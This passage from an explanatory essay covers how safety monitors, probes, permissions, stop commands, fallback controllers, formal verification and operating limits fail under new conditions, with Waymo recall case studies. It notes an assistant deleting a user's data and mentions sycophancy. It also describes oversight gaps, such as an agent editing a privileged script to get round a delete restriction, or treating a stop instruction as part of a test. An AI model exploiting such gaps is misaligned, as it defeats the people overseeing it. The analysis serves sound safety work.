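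In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes for a different purpose, predicting whether a language model's answer is correct. They scored each probe by rejecting the answers it rated least reliable and measuring how much the quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 matches a perfect ranking, 0 matches chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. The table gives results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test sets.

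| Method | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a range of other datasets | Trained on several datasets for a different task | Trained on one dataset for a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on middle-layer activations | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on attention, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

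The two probes are equally good on familiar data, so an ordinary test would not show which one to prefer. After a change of task, one is still useful and the other is worse than chance. The last row is the probability the model gave its own answer, which needs no labelled examples. On short answers from both models in the study, only one trained method beat it on unfamiliar data, in one setting and by 0.02. On longer answers it was no better than chance, and the probes were nearly as poor once the data changed.

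### Why a probe can fail when the information remains

Stacey and colleagues found that probes worked well again when trained and tested on the new data. The activations therefore still contained information about whether an answer was correct, but the old probes no longer detected it properly.

For example, suppose the activations consist of two numbers. In training, correct answers have activations (1, 0) and wrong ones (−1, 0), so a probe learns to check whether the first number is positive. In deployment, correct answers have (1, 1) and wrong ones (1, −1). The probe now rates every answer correct, although checking whether the second number is positive would make no mistakes. Calling an answer correct when the two numbers add up to more than 0.5 would work in both settings. But the second number was always 0 in training, so the training data provide no reason to choose this rule over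 the one the probe learned.

No probe could work after merging. Here, some labelled examples from the new setting are enough to repair the probe, but someone has to know that the setting has changed and collect them.

The direction a probe uses can stay useful under some shifts. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models lists that paired nouns with action words, added distracting text, and asked which action went with a given noun. A probe could often recover the right action from the activations when the model gave a wrong one, so disagreement between probe and model was a sign of error. On six models, the researchers then froze the probes and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. Under each shift, this disagreement signal detected errors better than the model's own confidence on all six models, by an average of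 0.100 in AUROC. When two shifts occurred together, it was better on five of the six.

These shifts are milder than those in the previous study because the task stays the same. The result also concerns the probes' advantage over the model's confidence, which can persist even if both get worse. The models were small and the task was synthetic, so the result may not carry over to monitoring a frontier model for misbehaviour.

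### Failures that appear only in use

Users may react to a failure that testers couldn't list in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find such failures without specifying their type beforehand. OpenAI searches past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood worsened. A reasoning model then examines whether the assistant did something wrong that might explain the change, and groups the problems it finds into common themes.

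Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to remove individual cells or whole rows. The assistant guessed rows and provided no backup. The user ran the code and reported that it had deleted all their data. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without that feedback. Because this method relies on outcomes, it can't find a failure before release or prevent the first harm.

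The method also works better with stronger models. On a test set with expert labels, GPT-5 found real problems more accurately than OpenAI's older o3, which did better than o1. As a check, the method recovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversations alone.

A change in the user's mood is only a rough guide to where the failures are. If it occurred in a tenth of conversations, and those were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would contain only about 18% of all violations, and the search would miss the rest. Some failures may improve the user's mood. Extreme sycophancy, one of the seven failures in MOOD, means telling users what they want to hear, so a search for unhappy users could easily miss it.

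## Which guarantees do not depend on recognising the new feature?

A monitor helps with a new failure only if it flags it, but a speed limiter works even when nothing in the car recognises the danger. If the limiter reduces every command above 10 m/s to 10 m/s, the driving software can't command a higher speed, whatever the cameras show. More generally, let A be a set of permitted actions, and let a filter replace any action outside A with one inside it. Then

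filter(g(φ(x))) ∈ A for every input x.

This guarantee holds even if the representation φ does not distinguish an icy road from a dry one, because it requires no assumption about where x comes from. But it covers only actions, and whether a permitted action is harmless still depends on the environment.

### Stopping for any obstacle

A vehicle with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a needs a distance of

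d = v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², this is 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 m. If the vehicle always keeps that much clear road ahead, it can stop before a fallen tree, a sofa or an object that nobody has ever seen. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, describe such a check for an industrial robot that must not collide with people. The robot compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses, so no classifier has to decide whether the obstacle is a person.

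The check assumes that the laser senses the obstacle, but the laser may miss a pane of clear glass. It also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. An obstacle approaching at 5 m/s covers another 10.8 m in the 2.2 seconds the vehicle takes to stop, so the vehicle would need about 24 m.

The check also assumes a value for friction. On ice, with braking of 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 5 + 33.3 = 38.3 m. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that begins to react 13.3 m from an obstacle hits it at 8.7 m/s. The rule works for new objects because the formula doesn't depend on the type of object, but it fails on black ice because the vehicle puts a braking value into the formula that is too high.

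Engineers could assume ice everywhere. With 13.3 m of clear road, the vehicle would have to stay below 5.6 m/s, even on dry summer days. At this lower limit, it could stop in time on any surface that allows braking of at least 1.5 m/s², but on a surface that allowed only 0.5 m/s², it would need 34 m to stop. A car that measures traction can go faster on dry roads, but it measures traction only under its wheels, not 20 m ahead.

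Limits on force have a similar weakness. A robot arm whose motors can't push with more than 50 newtons has the same limit whether it is pushing on a person or a box. But a push that is harmless to a shoulder can injure an eye. A moving arm can also strike harder than its motors can push, so it needs a speed limit as well.

### Permissions, backups and stop commands

For software agents, the equivalent of a speed limiter is a restriction on permissions. An agent with read-only database credentials can't use them to delete records, however badly it misinterprets its task. In the AISI cybersecurity test described earlier, Mythos 5 could not have attacked an outside developer if the test machines had been disconnected from the internet, however the model interpreted the situation.

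Permissions can leave gaps too. An agent that isn't allowed to delete files may be allowed to edit a script that a more privileged program runs every night. If the agent edits the script to delete files, they will be deleted even though the restriction still holds for the agent's own commands. Engineers have to know about the script to close this gap.

Reversible steps limit the damage from permitted actions that turn out to be wrong. In the earlier example of the Excel macro, a backup would have let the user restore the deleted data without anyone detecting the assistant's mistake in advance. This works only if the backup is complete and still exists when the user notices the error. A backup cannot undo some steps, such as sending an email.

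A stop command has to act on something the model doesn't control, such as its power supply, network connection or account. A written instruction to stop is another input, which the model may misread or take for part of a test. Even a reliable command can come late. If a person needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and the agent takes ten actions per second, it will take 300 actions before the person notices. Stop commands are therefore most useful when those earlier actions can be undone.

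### Fallback controllers and runtime monitors

A fixed limit has to suit the worst situation, so it restricts the system all the time. Control engineers can avoid some of this restriction with a *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complex controller with a simple fallback. The complex controller runs the system as long as the fallback could still bring it to safety. A *runtime monitor* checks the system while it operates and triggers the switch to the fallback.

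Suppose the complex controller is a neural network that drives at 10 m/s, the fallback applies the brakes and needs 13.3 m to stop the vehicle, and the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.2 seconds. The vehicle moves 2 m between checks. At 16 m from the obstacle, the monitor lets the network continue, because the vehicle will still have room to stop at the next check, at 14 m. At 14 m, the next check would come too late, at 12 m, so the fallback takes over and the vehicle stops with 0.7 m to spare. If the vehicle starts with enough room to stop, and every step the monitor permits leaves enough room, it always has enough room. This proof doesn't depend on how the network works or what it was trained on.

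On ice, the same monitor approves every step until 14 m remain, then switches to brakes that need 38 m to stop. A fallback is therefore safe only if the monitor measures every variable that determines whether the fallback will work, or assumes a bad enough value for those it can't measure. The fallback must also be independent of the fault. If it uses the same camera or representation as the network, one new feature can make both fail.

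Ferreira and colleagues write that engineers keep safety monitors simple to make them reliable, but in their example of emergency braking, a simple sensor isn't enough. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can't tell the two apart, and a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. The car therefore needs a camera and a learned model, so the guarantee again depends on recognition.

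Another monitor can check the learned model's output. However, if an object belongs to no category the model knows, Ferreira and colleagues advise against a recovery action that relies on a better estimate of the correct answer. The car could instead treat any object it hasn't confidently identified as if it were a pedestrian. That covers new objects the model is unsure about, but not those it merges with moving vehicles.

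The fallback also has to leave the system in a safe state. A factory robot can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. A system that refuses to answer has the same problem if the person who should take over isn't available.

### Proofs about a modelled world

The braking argument is a small example of *formal verification*, in which engineers prove that a system meets a specification for every case that a mathematical model allows. Let B(M) be the set of behaviours the model allows and B(W) the set that can occur in the real world. A proof that every behaviour in B(M) is safe also covers the real world if

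B(W) ⊆ B(M).

If braking is always 6 m/s² in the model, B(M) contains no icy roads. The theorem that 13.4 m is enough to stop from 10 m/s remains true, but it doesn't apply to a car on ice. If the model instead allows any value between 1.5 and 8 m/s², it covers ice as well, and the provable distance rises to 38.4 m. This wider model is an *overapproximation*, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and possibly some things that can't. It doesn't need to include the reason friction varies.

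Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around such guarantees. Their approach combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate these effects conservatively, but it doesn't have to be complete. This approach is attractive for handling new features because a proof covers every situation the model allows, including ones nobody has listed, whereas testers can only try situations they think of.

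Critics doubt that anyone can build the models. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get models and initial data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares one proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't know what much of human RNA does. He supports using AI to develop formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

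In a reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe points out that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can itself limit the probability of harm. This answers the charge of promising perfection but not the objection about incomplete models, because the probability is also calculated inside the model. Overall,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model covers the situation) + P(the model does not cover the situation).

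If the verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the model omits something relevant, the bound on the probability of harm is about 1%. The second term has to come from outside the proof, much as the cap on the share of new cases had to come from outside the training data.

A safety guarantee is conditional, and a monitor can check its conditions while the system runs. If a proof assumes braking of at least 6 m/s² and the car measures 1.5 m/s² the next time it brakes, the car can detect that the proof no longer applies and slow down. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the approach's proponents, likes the idea of monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection is too strong, because it ignores the guarantee's conditions. The commenter also calls it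 "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes combining verification with monitoring. Its agents would refine a predictive model as they act, build a symbolic version of it for verification, and detect and correct departures from the specification.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a learned world model is safe. Errors in observations, memory or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions, and these errors can persist when the model is updated.

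The critics are most convincing about specifications such as "this molecule will harm nobody", which would require a model of human biology. A specification such as "this program never commands more than 10 m/s" is much easier to prove because it needs only a model of the program and the computer it runs on, but it guarantees less.

### Operational design domains

Engineers can restrict the situations in which a system operates instead of modelling every situation. The system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. In traditional safety engineering, as Dietterich (2025) describes in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, engineers divide the ODD into scenarios, analyse the hazards in each, and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then design the system and validate that it keeps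 risk to that level.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, or someone misuses the vehicle in a foreseeable way. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), and they use analysis and testing to find unknown ones. The aim is to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable, although no amount of testing can show that the set is empty.

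Even showing that the risk of a death is small takes a lot of driving. One target that Dietterich cites is at most one death in 100 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, from driving alone, a fleet would need about 300 million hours without a death. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's November recall, would have to drive day and night for about 7.6 years. The result would apply only to conditions like those in which the cars had driven.

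Dietterich therefore recommends tracking anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone gets hurt. Some near misses are hard to recognise. If a car must stay 2 m from pedestrians and one jumps out of its way, the car may record no problem because the gap stayed above 2 m. Detecting this near miss requires working out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

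An operational design domain (ODD) protects against a new feature only if the system stays inside it. A boundary on a map can be enforced without recognising the feature, but a rule such as "do not drive on flooded roads" seems to require recognising floods. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes an alternative. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's interim remedy was to change its maps and weather rules so that cars avoid faster roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. If the weather data and maps are good enough, this protects a car even when it fails to detect the water or responds badly to it.

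General-purpose AI mostly lacks this option because, as Dietterich notes, it has no defined operational design domain (ODD) except in narrow applications. A developer who can't list the situations in which people will use a model can still restrict the model's permissions.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway recalls in 2026 included one remedy that relied on recognising construction zones and one that did not. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, which did not depend on recognition, while it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority,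 and reduce speed when the car might be in one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

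By November, Waymo knew about construction closures, and its training data probably included some. Outsiders can't tell whether anything about these closures was new to the software. The pause works either way, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway closure, even if its software wouldn't recognise one. But the pause doesn't keep cars out of closed lanes on city streets, and it removes a useful service. It may also increase risk if riders switch to human drivers who crash more often.

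Waymo's average safety record is nevertheless very good. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

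An average like this can hide a very dangerous setting if the setting is rare. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a closed lane, and the cars have one injury crash for every 1,000 such miles. That is about 265 times the human average, but it would add only 0.1 to the fleet's overall rate, bringing it to 0.77 per million miles, still 80% below the human average. The fleet would lose its whole advantage only if its cars had an injury crash about every 32 miles in that setting.

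These numbers are invented. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to its injury-crash rate even if the data extended to November. The human figures also exclude freeways, and neither side's data include much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record is strong evidence about ordinary driving on city streets where Waymo operates, but it provides little evidence about freeway closures or icy roads.

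Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Once the cars return to the freeways, safety at a closure will again depend partly on whether they recognise it.
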